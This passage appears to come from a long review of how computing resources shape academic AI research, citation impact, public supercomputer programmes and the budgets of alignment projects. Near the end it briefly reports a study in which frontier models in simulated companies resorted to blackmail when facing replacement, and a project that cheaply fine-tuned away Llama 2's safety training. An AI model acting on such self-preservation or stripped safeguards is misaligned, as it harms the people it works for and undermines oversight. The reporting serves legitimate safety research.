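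The result depends on which papers a paper is ranked against. OpenAlex, a public research database, sorts papers into fields in its own way. With its percentiles, the gain for a tenfold increase in compute fell to 1.3 points (range −0.5 to 3.0), so there may be no gain.

The two rows on citation counts differ because a few papers receive a very large share of the citations. Those papers strongly affect the average but have little effect on the figure for a typical paper, so hardware seems to matter more for big successes than for ordinary papers. Chen and colleagues also found that a tenfold rise in capability went with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of being among the most-cited 5% of papers, which is a large increase relative to that 5% baseline. A funder who hopes for a few very influential papers might therefore value hardware more than the gain of one percentile point suggests.

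### Why a real difference explains so little

Adding hardware capability to the regression raised its R², the share of the variation in citation percentiles that the model accounts for, by only 0.0042. Hardware therefore accounted for an extra 0.42% of the variation. The increase can be this small even if hardware makes a difference to citations, because R² also depends on how much citations vary for other reasons. The slope gives the average difference in citations between papers with more and less hardware.

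Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) is about 29 points. With an R² of 0.0042, the part of that spread linked to hardware is √0.0042 × 29, or about 1.9 points. At 3.52 points per tenfold rise in hardware capability, this corresponds to a difference in capability of about 3.4 times, which must be typical among otherwise similar papers. A typical difference in hardware therefore goes with a shift of about two percentile points, although papers commonly differ by dozens.

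Suppose one paper used 40 GPUs and another, on the same topic in the same year, used four. The regression predicts that the first will rank 3.5 points higher. In about 53 of 100 such pairs, the paper with more GPUs would get more citations. This advantage is too small to distinguish from chance in a few pairs, but it becomes visible across 2,194 papers because most of the other differences between them average out.

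Other information about a paper doesn't predict its citations well either. In a slightly smaller sample, conference, year, topic and team size together explained about 9% of the variation. Adding the authors' earlier citations and experience, the standing of their institutions and the type of collaboration raised this to about 13%. These additions explained over ten times as much extra variation as hardware did. This could mean that people matter more than GPUs, or that researchers cite famous colleagues more readily.

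Chen and colleagues then looked separately at the number of GPUs and their age. Having ten times as many GPUs was associated with a gain of 4.6 percentile points, and using chips from the A100's generation or later with a gain of 4.2. Only the number of GPUs was clearly linked to awards, with ten times as many GPUs associated with 1.7 times the odds of winning one. That would raise a 2% chance to about 3.5%. Because only 111 papers won awards, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

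Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found that influence was linked less strongly to the number of GPUs alone than to total speed. This may be because they did not adjust their comparison, so fast chips may mainly be a sign that a paper came from a rich organisation.

### Academic, industry and mixed teams

If compute brings influence, companies' papers should receive more citations, because companies have more hardware on average. Yue (2023) reported in *I, Google* that papers at leading AI conferences received an average of 115 citations if a company was involved and 38 if not.

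Most of that gap probably reflects whom companies hire. To remove this effect, Yue studied 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared each person's university papers with their company papers. After adjustment for differences between fields, the company papers received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method. The advantage was larger among highly cited papers and at companies that published more AI research, which Yue treats as a sign of greater resources.

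Comparing the same researchers' papers with and without a company team gives stronger evidence than comparing different people, but it measures the combined effect of everything the company provides. A researcher who works with a company team gets its data, engineers and publicity as well as its GPUs. The company also influences the topic. Yue found that these researchers' company papers were more often about engineering and language processing, and less often about medicine or physics. Researchers may also save their most promising ideas for the team with better resources.

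Yue gives the example of a 2015 paper on distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier. Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google extended it to neural networks and used the company's data and computers to show that it worked at scale. A conference rejected the paper, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations. Much of the recognition went to the people who could test the idea on large models rather than to the academics who had it first.

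Citations measure attention, and academics do better on some measures of originality. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, compared teams at AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers from 2015, all-industry teams were 74% more likely than all-academic teams to write one in the most-cited 10%. But academic papers drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work, such as Bayesian statistics, neural networks and chest X-rays. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high for unusual combinations as the median industry paper. Academic teams still had fewer citations and more unusual combinations after the researchers adjusted for team size, seniority and field.

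Mixed teams received the most citations, although their lead shrank after the same adjustments. Liang and colleagues also compared mixed teams by their first author, who usually does most of the work, and their last author, who usually supervises it. Mixed teams with academics in both positions had fewer citations and more novel papers, like purely academic teams, while those with company researchers in both positions resembled industry teams. Liang and colleagues didn't record whose machines the teams used, but if the academic-led teams could use their partners' machines, this pattern suggests that something other than hardware accounts for much of the difference.

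Studies disagree about whether industry or academic papers do more to change the direction of research. They usually measure this with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the older works it built on. Liang and colleagues found that industry papers scored 42% higher on average than academic ones. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project by Chow and Poon at the University of Hong Kong, found the opposite in nearly 400,000 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. After adjustment, academic papers had a 10.3% chance of being in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 7.8% for both industry and mixed papers. Industry papers were the most likely to be in the most-cited tenth, with a 19.3% chance, compared with 15.4% for mixed papers and 9.4% for academic ones.

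The two groups used different collections of papers, and a few extreme scores can raise an average without changing how many papers reach the top tenth. A paper with only one citation can also get the highest possible score on the index if no other paper, including the one that cites it, cites any of its references. Academic papers receive fewer citations, so this could explain some of their advantage in Chow and Poon's results.

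Industry papers may be cited more partly because industry teams cite each other. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams were especially likely to do this. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies were more insular in their citations and favoured recent work more strongly. Publicity could also contribute, since Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that papers with company authors received more citations and considerably more attention online. They also describe an earlier study by Hartmann and Henkel that found company and academic papers about equal in quality between 2004 and 2016, so the advantage may be fairly recent.

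Joining a company doesn't reliably make a researcher more influential. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved. This may not contradict Yue's result, because companies often hire people just after their greatest success, which few people can repeat wherever they work. Yue avoided this problem by studying people who held academic and industry jobs at the same time.

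### What could create a link without compute causing it

Missing data might distort the results for hardware. If teams with large clusters mention them mainly when a project goes well, large clusters will look more useful than they are. Chen and colleagues found that company involvement and collaboration did little to predict which papers gave details of their GPUs. That is reassuring, but the check didn't cover citations, so teams may still disclose their hardware more often when a project succeeds. Papers that used a company's model over the internet may also have relied on a lot of compute without reporting any GPUs.

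Errors in the reported numbers probably have the opposite effect. Mistakes such as reporting 8 GPUs when a group used 16 make the slope look flatter than it is, provided they are unrelated to citations. Leaving out the hours has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers by hand and found some information about run times, numbers of runs or tokens in only 38% of them. The true link between citations and compute used could therefore be stronger than 3.5 points per tenfold rise.

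Well-known professors find it easier to get both GPUs and citations. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and experience and for the standing of their institutions, the gain fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 points. But earlier citations don't measure the ability of a brilliant student who has not published yet. The adjustment could also remove some of the real effect of compute, if the authors' reputations came partly from having good hardware earlier in their careers.

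Topic is a further problem, because the subjects that use the most compute have also been the most fashionable. Papers on AI agents and on models that write code reported far more hardware than papers on syntax. Chen and colleagues sorted the papers into 29 topics and compared papers within each, but the topics are broad. "Language modelling" could include both a new method for pre-training and a study of a small model's grammar. If the pre-training paper is cited more because its subject interests more people, the extra citations will seem to result from its use of more GPUs.

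Looking only at accepted papers may also make compute seem less useful than it is. Suppose a conference accepts papers that have either a very clever idea or an impressive large experiment. The accepted papers that used few GPUs will then have unusually clever ideas, and those ideas will help them do well.

Chen and colleagues provide a partial check on this using Findings papers, which narrowly miss the main programme of language conferences but are still published. Among 1,620 of these, a tenfold rise in capability went with a gain of 4.6 points. This is slightly more than the 3.5 in the main programme, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewers also accepted the Findings papers, so this doesn't show what would happen with papers they reject.

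Projects that researchers never started are the hardest to account for. If a student gives up a planned pre-training experiment for lack of GPUs and writes a good paper on prompting instead, the citation data include only a successful paper that used little compute. Adjusting for topic or reputation can't recover the missing experiment.

### What happened when researchers got more computing time

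Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, avoided many of these problems by studying how XSEDE, the predecessor of ACCESS, allocated time on American supercomputers. Researchers requested computing time, and a committee then recommended an amount for each project based on what it needed, as if the supply were unlimited. There was never enough, so every quarter the programme used a formula to cut the recommendations to fit the time available.

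Two projects with the same assessed need could therefore get different amounts of computing time, depending on how much other projects requested. Boudou and McKeon used these differences to compare 711 projects. Because they knew each project's assessed need, they didn't have to assume that projects with more computing time were otherwise similar to those with less.

Boudou and McKeon found that 10% more computing time led to 15% more papers. Researchers with more computing time also moved towards newer and less popular topics, including some they had never worked on before, and covered more topics in each paper. These papers appeared in journals of the same quality but received fewer citations. Boudou and McKeon think this is probably because fewer people work on those topics.

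In the conference data, more hardware went with slightly more citations, so a funder would expect extra compute to increase citations. At XSEDE, however, more computing time caused researchers to do more work that attracted less attention. If that work was valuable, a funder who judged the programme by citations per paper would have wrongly concluded that the extra time was wasted. The XSEDE result also supports the idea that limited compute affects what academics choose to study.

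The XSEDE result may not apply closely to AI. XSEDE served many sciences, and many of its users ran large simulations that they couldn't easily move to another machine, whereas an AI researcher can often switch to a smaller model. All of the projects had applied for supercomputer time, so they had a clear use for more of it. The effect on the number of papers probably holds only for small changes. If it continued at the same rate, doubling the time would produce almost three times as many papers, which seems unlikely.

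Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, studied a much larger change, the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between the early 1950s and 1969. These machines were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in 1952, and the University of Chicago received the same model as a gift in 1958. Researchers could rarely use a computer outside their own university.

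Aldighieri and Malpassi made three comparisons at once:

1. They compared each university before and after its first computer arrived.
2. Within each university, they compared subjects that had relied heavily on calculation by hand in the early 1940s with subjects that hadn't.
3. They compared the gap between those subjects with the same gap at universities that were still waiting for a computer.

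The second step removes anything that helped a whole university, such as a new president who was good at raising money. The third removes national trends, such as a growing interest in physics.

After ten years, calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences were producing about 15% more papers than other areas because of the computers, and their papers were receiving about 22% more citations. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% in papers and 32% in citations. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that researchers already had good problems and lacked only the means to solve them. Weather forecasting is their clearest example, because Lewis Fry Richardson had described how to do it numerically in 1922, decades before a computer made it practical.

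Compute can therefore increase both the amount and the influence of research when a lack of it holds researchers back. But getting a first computer made entirely new kinds of work possible, while going from four GPUs to eight mostly lets a group do the same work faster. The historical result is more relevant to experiments that academics can't run at all, such as pre-training a very large model.

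*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014) found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science. Few historians use supercomputers, so the result for history suggests that these universities had other advantages that the comparison did not account for. The result for computer science is out of date, because it came before most AI researchers needed large numbers of GPUs.

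### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies gave GPUs to AI researchers at random. A funder could do so by inviting applications for compute, rejecting applicants who couldn't use it well and holding a lottery among the rest. Before the draw, each group would list the projects it planned to run with its current hardware and those it would run with more. Researchers studying the lottery could then see which projects the winners took up and which the losers dropped, including projects that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

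Citations would be a poor main outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.5 percentile points, the experiment would need about 1,100 papers from the winners and as many from the losers. If each group wrote ten papers during the study, that would take at least 110 winning groups, and probably more, because papers from the same group tend to do similarly well. Giving 110 groups 40 H100s each instead of four would cost more than $100 million a year in total, at $3 per GPU-hour.

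Changes in topic and in the number of finished projects are probably larger, so a smaller lottery could detect them. Experts could also rate the papers without knowing who wrote them or what hardware the authors used, which would reduce the influence of reputation. Repeating Boudou and McKeon's analysis using only AI projects on public computers would cost even less, if the programmes that run those computers still cut requests by a formula.

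A third group of applicants could receive the value of the GPUs in cash. If they spent most of it on students and engineers and did as well as the groups with GPUs, compute was probably not their main constraint. If they spent it on GPUs, a funder would learn that they preferred more compute to more staff.

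## How far cheaper training, open models and public computers narrow the gap

Universities won't get clusters the size of OpenAI's any time soon, but academics have other ways to do larger experiments. They can train models more cheaply, study models that someone else has trained, or apply for time on a public computer. Each helps with some kinds of research and does little for others.

### Pre-training a model on four GPUs

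*$100K or 100 Days*, a paper from Brown University, estimated how long nine well-known models would take to train on GPUs that academics commonly have. The aim was to test the common assumption that academics can't pre-train language models at all. One of the nine was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, which its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. The paper estimated that four A100s could train the same model in 18 days, which is six times as long but uses 72 GPU-days of computing instead of 192.

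With default software settings, the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days. Some of the improvement came from methods that speed up training with no drawback for the user. For example, software can translate the whole model into instructions suited to the GPU, and programmers have written faster versions of the most common calculations.

The team also tried methods that save memory by doing extra work. A GPU can throw away intermediate results and recalculate them later, or several GPUs can each store part of the model instead of a full copy. The extra work takes time, but the freed memory lets each GPU process more text at once, which sometimes makes training faster overall.

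Because it is hard to predict which methods will help, the team timed up to 22 combinations for each model and machine. The best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median. The median was slower than using no memory-saving methods, so a student who picked settings at random would probably have slowed training down. Testing all the combinations takes a few hours, which is little time compared with a training run that lasts weeks.

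None of these methods changes the model's design or training recipe, so the result should be the same model. But the Brown team didn't train Pythia-1B to the end. They timed a few steps on random data and multiplied up, and the 18 days looks optimistic. Pythia-1B learned from about 300 billion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 10⁹ parameters × (3 × 10¹¹) tokens = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs

Four A100s at full speed could do about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs in 18 days. To finish the job in that time, they would have to run at more than 90% of peak speed, which real training runs don't come close to. At a more typical 40% of peak, the job would take about 42 days, almost exactly what the team measured with default settings. A real run would probably take longer than 18 days, but even six weeks is manageable for a group that owns its machine.

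### Paying to wait less

The Brown team also compared the cost of different machines. The last column of this table follows their method of spreading the purchase price over five years, and shows the cost of each run based on the number of days it takes.

| Machine | Price in 2024 | Days to train Pythia-1B | Hardware cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 109 | $250 |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 | $350 |
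| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 | $550 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 | $800 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 | $550 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 | $550 |

The slowest machine is also the cheapest per run, although electricity costs remove much of its advantage. Two RTX 3090s would use about 1,800 kilowatt-hours in 109 days, while eight H100s would use about 540 in four days. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds roughly $270 to a run on the 3090s and $80 to a run on the H100s.

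Slow training has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. A slow machine can be good enough to repeat a known training method, but it is poorly suited to finding a new one. A paper that needs five runs with different seeds would take 18 months on the two RTX 3090s and 20 days on the eight H100s. A student who finds a bug in the tenth week of a 109-day run has lost most of a semester.

Larger models quickly become impractical to train. By the same optimistic estimates, four A100s would need 71 days to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 170 days to train the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Two RTX 3090s would need nearly 20 years to train the larger model.

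Across the models the Brown team tested, its settings for training on eight A100s used about a third of the compute the original developers used. But OpenAI used nearly fifty times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 as for GPT-4 in 2023, and a threefold reduction offsets only about ten months of that growth. The methods are also public, so companies can use them on their own runs.

### Falling prices and a moving frontier

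The price of running AI models has fallen much faster than the cost of training them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell by about 47% each quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

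One example is GPQA Diamond, an exam with 198 PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. The cost of the whole exam fell from about $59 to 8 cents.

Falling AI prices help academics who test finished models, because they can afford many more questions, prompts and repeated trials. They also help anyone who uses AI agents to write code or run experiments. But Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader, Nils H. Lehr, asked in the comments how much of the fall in prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss, which investors may not fund indefinitely.

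The cost of reaching a given score also falls more slowly over time. It falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A researcher who needs this year's best performance can therefore save a lot by waiting a year, but somewhat less by waiting a second year.

Groups that train models benefit much less from the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score, because they have to buy compute. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, that cost has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute.

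Even if prices fell 13-fold every year, the gap wouldn't close, because companies pay the lower prices too. Suppose a university group spends $10,000 a year on AI and a company spends $10 million. If both can do 13 times as much with the same money next year, the company can still do 1,000 times as much as the group. If the company also triples its budget, the ratio rises to 3,000.

Companies keep spending more to reach higher scores. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Evaluating the best models on the hardest tests could cost thousands of dollars, so academics who want to test the newest models can still face high costs even as older models get cheaper.

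The gap may be more usefully described as a delay. At the average rate of decline, an experiment that costs $13,000 this year would cost $1,000 next year and less than $100 the year after. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier.

How much a delay matters depends on the research. Researchers studying how language models represent grammar can use the same model for years if it is good enough. But someone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous ability in a new model can't wait until it runs on a desktop computer, because millions of people may have used it by then.

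### What outsiders can do with a finished model

Suppose a researcher notices that a chatbot sometimes reports running a calculation that it never ran. The table shows what the researcher could find out with each kind of access.

| Access | What it allows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid queries to a company's model | Measuring how often this happens and which prompts make it more likely | The model's internal calculations, and any guarantee that the company will keep the model available |
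| An open-weight model | Looking for internal signs of the behaviour, and fine-tuning the model to remove it | The text that the model learned from |
| An open-weight model with its training data and code | Searching the data for text that could have taught the behaviour | Proof that the text caused it |
| Training from scratch | Training one model with that text and one without, then comparing them | Usually, enough GPUs to do this with a large model |

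Researchers can often show that a problem exists using only paid queries to a model, without any GPUs of their own. The American public programme described below gives out AI tokens and credits as well as computing time, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The tokens and credits can be more useful than a share of a supercomputer to a group that studies model behaviour.

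Researchers who want to know what happens inside a model need its parameters. They can download an open-weight model and keep a copy that nobody else can change or withdraw, so other groups can repeat the work later. Researchers can also fine-tune it for a few dollars, for example to see how easily a user could undo its safety training.

Findings from open-weight models may not apply to the models companies sell. An internal sign of deception found in several open models may also exist in a commercial one, but someone with access to that model has to check. Comparing a company's model before and after safety training also requires special access, since the public normally gets only the later version.

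Access programmes vary in how much access to a model they give researchers. OpenAI's programme for GPT-3 let researchers query the model, while Meta's for OPT gave them the parameters. Having the parameters allows far more kinds of research, but it also makes leaks more likely, which is one reason companies hesitate to share the parameters of their most valuable models.

NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. In Britain, the public research funder UKRI announced £60 million in June 2026 for two university-led labs. One will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computers. If the second lab succeeds, it could help universities more than many extra GPUs would.

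### Questions that need a new training run

Memorisation shows why access to a finished model isn't always enough. Language models can repeat passages from their training text, including copyrighted books and personal information. A researcher with an open model and its training data can find that many of the sentences it has memorised appeared often in training. But sentences that appear often may also be simpler. Without changing the data and retraining the model, the researcher can't easily tell whether repetition or simplicity caused the memorisation.

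In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues solved this problem by running an experiment during pre-training. The team, from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, trained models in pairs. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text with extra passages mixed in, such as invented biographies, extracts from books and questions from well-known tests. They randomly assigned each extra passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

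The number of times each passage appeared was random, so simple passages were as likely as difficult ones to appear 256 times. Any average difference in how well the models remembered passages that appeared more or less often must therefore come from the repetition. The added text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, too little to harm the models' general abilities.

The main experiment used eight models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with or without the extra passages. Wei and colleagues found that a model remembers a passage less well when there is more other training text, even if the passage appears just as often, so a password that appears once is safer in a larger collection. They also inserted the passages at different stages of training in six more models, and found that models can forget sensitive text from early in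 training if it doesn't appear again.

Fine-tuning an existing model on the same passages would have cost far less, but it might have given the wrong answer. Wei and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that memorisation works differently in fine-tuning and pre-training.

The project used about 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, enough to run 64 of them for more than four months. That would cost $270,000 at the $1.35 an hour that one firm charged for an A100 in October 2026. The same work would take nearly six years on four A100s. The team got its GPUs through an American public programme, and a university group would have struggled to do the work without it.

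Wei and colleagues still had to keep the models small. They used the Brown team's results to choose sizes that other academics could handle, and their largest training set was a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. It is not known whether their results hold for frontier models, and only a company could test this directly. But they released all their models, data and code. Anyone with a 24-gigabyte desktop GPU can now run the 8-billion-parameter models and study how to remove private information from them, knowing exactly how often each biography appeared in the training data.

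### Britain's public supercomputers

Britain's main programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives academics, other public researchers and small companies free access to AI supercomputers. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* says the programme is meant to fix an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI. The first £250 million paid for two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

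In November 2026 the government published an initial evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 universities. Around two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits were worth the time and resources needed to get access. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", since government infrastructure usually takes years.

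These results show that people wanted the machines and managed to use them, but are much weaker evidence that the machines caused the innovations. The respondents had received something free and might hope to receive more. "Innovations, products or services" could also include anything from a new drug candidate to a small software improvement. The two-fifths also includes users outside universities.

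Salmon's account of the evaluation mentions no comparison group. Some users would have run their projects anyway on a university cluster or a rented machine, and evaluators can't tell how many without looking at similar researchers who had no access. Rejected applicants would be the obvious choice, but AIRR had enough capacity for its users in this period, so it may have turned away few good projects. Now that demand is approaching capacity, the programme will have to refuse or cut more requests. Evaluators could then compare projects that narrowly won time with ones that narrowly missed it, much as Boudou and McKeon did with American supercomputers.

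A companion report puts the return on Britain's public spending on AI compute at £6 for every £1. That figure depends on how much of the benefit would have happened without the spending.

Isambard-AI, which is large by academic standards, has about 5,400 GPUs from the H100's generation. At 40% of peak speed, the whole machine could match GPT-4's training compute in about four months and GPT-6 Astra's in about 15 years. But no project gets the whole machine. If 414 projects shared it equally all year, each would have about 13 GPUs, roughly three times what a typical academic could use in 2024.

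A public supercomputer's ranking is also hard to maintain. In November 2025, Isambard-AI ranked 11th among the world's supercomputers and Dawn 92nd. A year later they ranked 15th and 117th, although neither had become slower.

The UK government has promised more than £1 billion to make AIRR 20 times as large by 2030 as it was in 2025. UKRI lists up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million to upgrade Dawn, in Cambridge, which the government says should become about six times as powerful. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued for five years, capacity would grow nearly 400-fold, and AIRR's share would fall to about a twentieth of what it was, even after the 20-fold expansion. Growth may well slow before then, but British academics could still have far more GPUs in 2030 than they have now and be further behind the companies.

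Forecasts of British demand are little help in deciding how much to build. Salmon reports that a second consultancy, Technopolis, put current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and expects 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion hours would keep 3.8 million H100s running all year, more than a fifth of Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world. The study also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of demand. If that means 15% of hours, the programmes would need over 560,000 H100s, a hundred times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has. These numbers are very hard to believe as hours of actual use, but the 15% may refer to users, and "demand" may include computing that people want but don't get.

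### The American pilot

The United States has instead mostly shared out machines that already existed. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and connects researchers with federal supercomputers and computing, models and data from more than 25 private partners. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, counts over 800 research projects so far. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the programme is now becoming permanent, as Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

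In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single website where researchers can find and request resources. They will also coordinate the organisations that supply those resources and give users the kind of technical help that several respondents to the Georgetown survey wanted.

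NSF's announcement gives neither a budget for the centre nor the number of GPUs researchers will be able to use. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an article from the San Diego centre, puts the award at $35 million over five years. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, the award covers operations and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, so none of it will buy GPUs. Even if the whole award went to renting GPUs, $7 million a year would cover only about 270 H100s at $3 an hour.

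NSF announced a separate $100 million programme for regional AI infrastructure hubs in August 2026. It wants states, universities, companies and charities to form partnerships that expand access to computing. Some of the money could go on hardware, but it also has to cover data, training and other resources across many regions.

CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* gives the best available estimate of NAIRR's capacity, though it comes from outside the agency. It covers only the pilot's early systems, which it found were together about as powerful as 5,000 H100s. Researchers couldn't use all of that capacity, because the machines also served other programmes. CSET notes that only part of Delta, one of the larger machines, was available to NAIRR projects, and it was unclear how much.

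NAIRR projects received about 3.3 million hours of computing time, counted partly in GPU-hours and partly in machine-hours. CSET converts this to roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The early allocation for all projects combined was therefore only slightly more than OpenAI is estimated to have used to train GPT-3.5, and about a three-hundredth of what it used for GPT-6 Astra.

Divided equally among 800 projects, 3.3 million GPU-hours comes to about 4,100 each, enough to run four GPUs for six weeks. The true average is probably higher, because the pilot gained resources after CSET's count, but a programme that spreads its hours this widely can give each project only a small share. That share lets someone at a small college who had no GPUs fine-tune a model, but it is roughly what a department at a large university already had.

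Hubble used as many GPU-hours as 48 of those equal shares. To let academics answer questions about pre-training, a programme has to make a few awards of that size and give many smaller projects nothing, though the smaller groups can still use the models that the large projects produce. But both governments describe their programmes by the number of projects they support, which makes 48 small awards look much better than one award the size of Hubble's.

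## How alignment projects divide money between compute and staff

Alignment researchers face a smaller version of the choice between one Hubble and 48 modest awards, because money they spend on a large experiment is not available to pay someone to design the next one. The compute a project needs depends partly on the kind of experiment, but more on its size.

### Four kinds of experiment

Querying a company's model through its paid interface is the easiest way to start. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its staff mentor outside researchers for four months. In one project, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, some models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

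The cost of testing whether one model misbehaves more often than another depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, about 200 trials of each model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they are 1% and 2%, the same chance requires about 2,300 trials of each. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a short trial of 10,000 tokens costs 5 cents, and the larger comparison costs $230. But an agent working on a long task might use a million tokens per trial, which would raise the cost to $23,000. Discounts for text the model has already processed could reduce that considerably.

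Fine-tuning lets researchers change a model and observe the effect. In another fellowship project, a "teacher" model that favored owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. This happened only when both came from the same base model. *Compute Cluster*, a page from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), lists a project that used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2. For a few hundred dollars, the researchers cut the model's refusal rate for harmful instructions to below 1%.

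The 325-run fine-tuning project in the earlier example cost about $3,250 and used existing text. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must also generate the text it trains on. It generates many answers, and a score for each answer determines how the parameters change. An 8-billion-parameter model that generates 512 answers of 2,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps produces about a billion tokens. Training on them takes about 33 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Generating them takes another 44 H100-hours if the chips run at 10% of peak, which is plausible for text generation. Each run then costs about $230, and 325 runs cost about $75,000.

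Other researchers study a model's internals, which means recording the numbers it computes while producing an answer and working out what they represent. Anthropic's fellows released a tool that partly traces the steps behind a particular output. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, which costs about $520 a month to rent for 40 hours a week. A 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes, so it needs at least ten H100s, and in practice probably two machines with eight each. Renting both machines for the same hours costs $8,300 a month. Much of that pays for idle chips, because the rental continues while the researcher decides what to look at next.

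Training from scratch has the widest range of costs. Hubble's GPU time was worth about $270,000, but training ten one-billion-parameter models, five on data with some suspicious text and five on data without it, would cost about $2,500.

The table compares these costs with the $3,850 that an Anthropic fellow receives for a 40-hour week, according to Anthropic's job page. The first two rows are estimates based on the $5 token price, and the Hubble row uses the team's reported GPU-hours at $1.35 each. The other rows are estimates that assume $3 per H100-hour.

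| Experiment | Compute cost | Equivalent in a fellow's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two models in 2,300 short trials each | $230 | 2 hours |
| The same comparison with long agent tasks | $23,000 | 6 weeks |
| 325 ordinary fine-tuning runs | $3,250 | 4 days |
| 325 reinforcement learning runs | $75,000 | 19 weeks |
| Study the internals of an 8-billion-parameter model for a month | $520 | 5 hours |
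| Study the internals of a 400-billion-parameter model for a month | $8,300 | 2 weeks |
| Train ten small models from scratch | $2,500 | 3 days |
| Train the Hubble models | $270,000 | 70 weeks |

The long agent tests cost nine times as much as training the ten small models, even though the tests only queried a finished model. A funder therefore can't tell from the kind of experiment alone whether compute or staff pay will take up most of the budget.

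### What the fellowships provide

Anthropic's fellowship programme gives each fellow a stipend of about $16,700 a month and about $15,000 a month for compute, or about 90 cents of compute for every dollar of pay.

MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships in AI alignment, security and governance, has raised its compute allowance quickly. For its 12-week programme in summer 2026, it offered $15,000 in pay and $12,000 in compute. For the ten-week autumn programme, it offered $5,000 a month in pay and $8,000 a month in compute. Technical fellows who start in January 2027 can get up to $16,000 a month in compute. The table counts four weeks as a month for MATS, as MATS does when it reports its stipend.

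| Programme | Pay per month | Compute per month | Compute per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0.80 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $1.60 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to $2.50 |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | up to $8,000 | up to $1.25 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | $16,700 | about $15,000 | about $0.90 |

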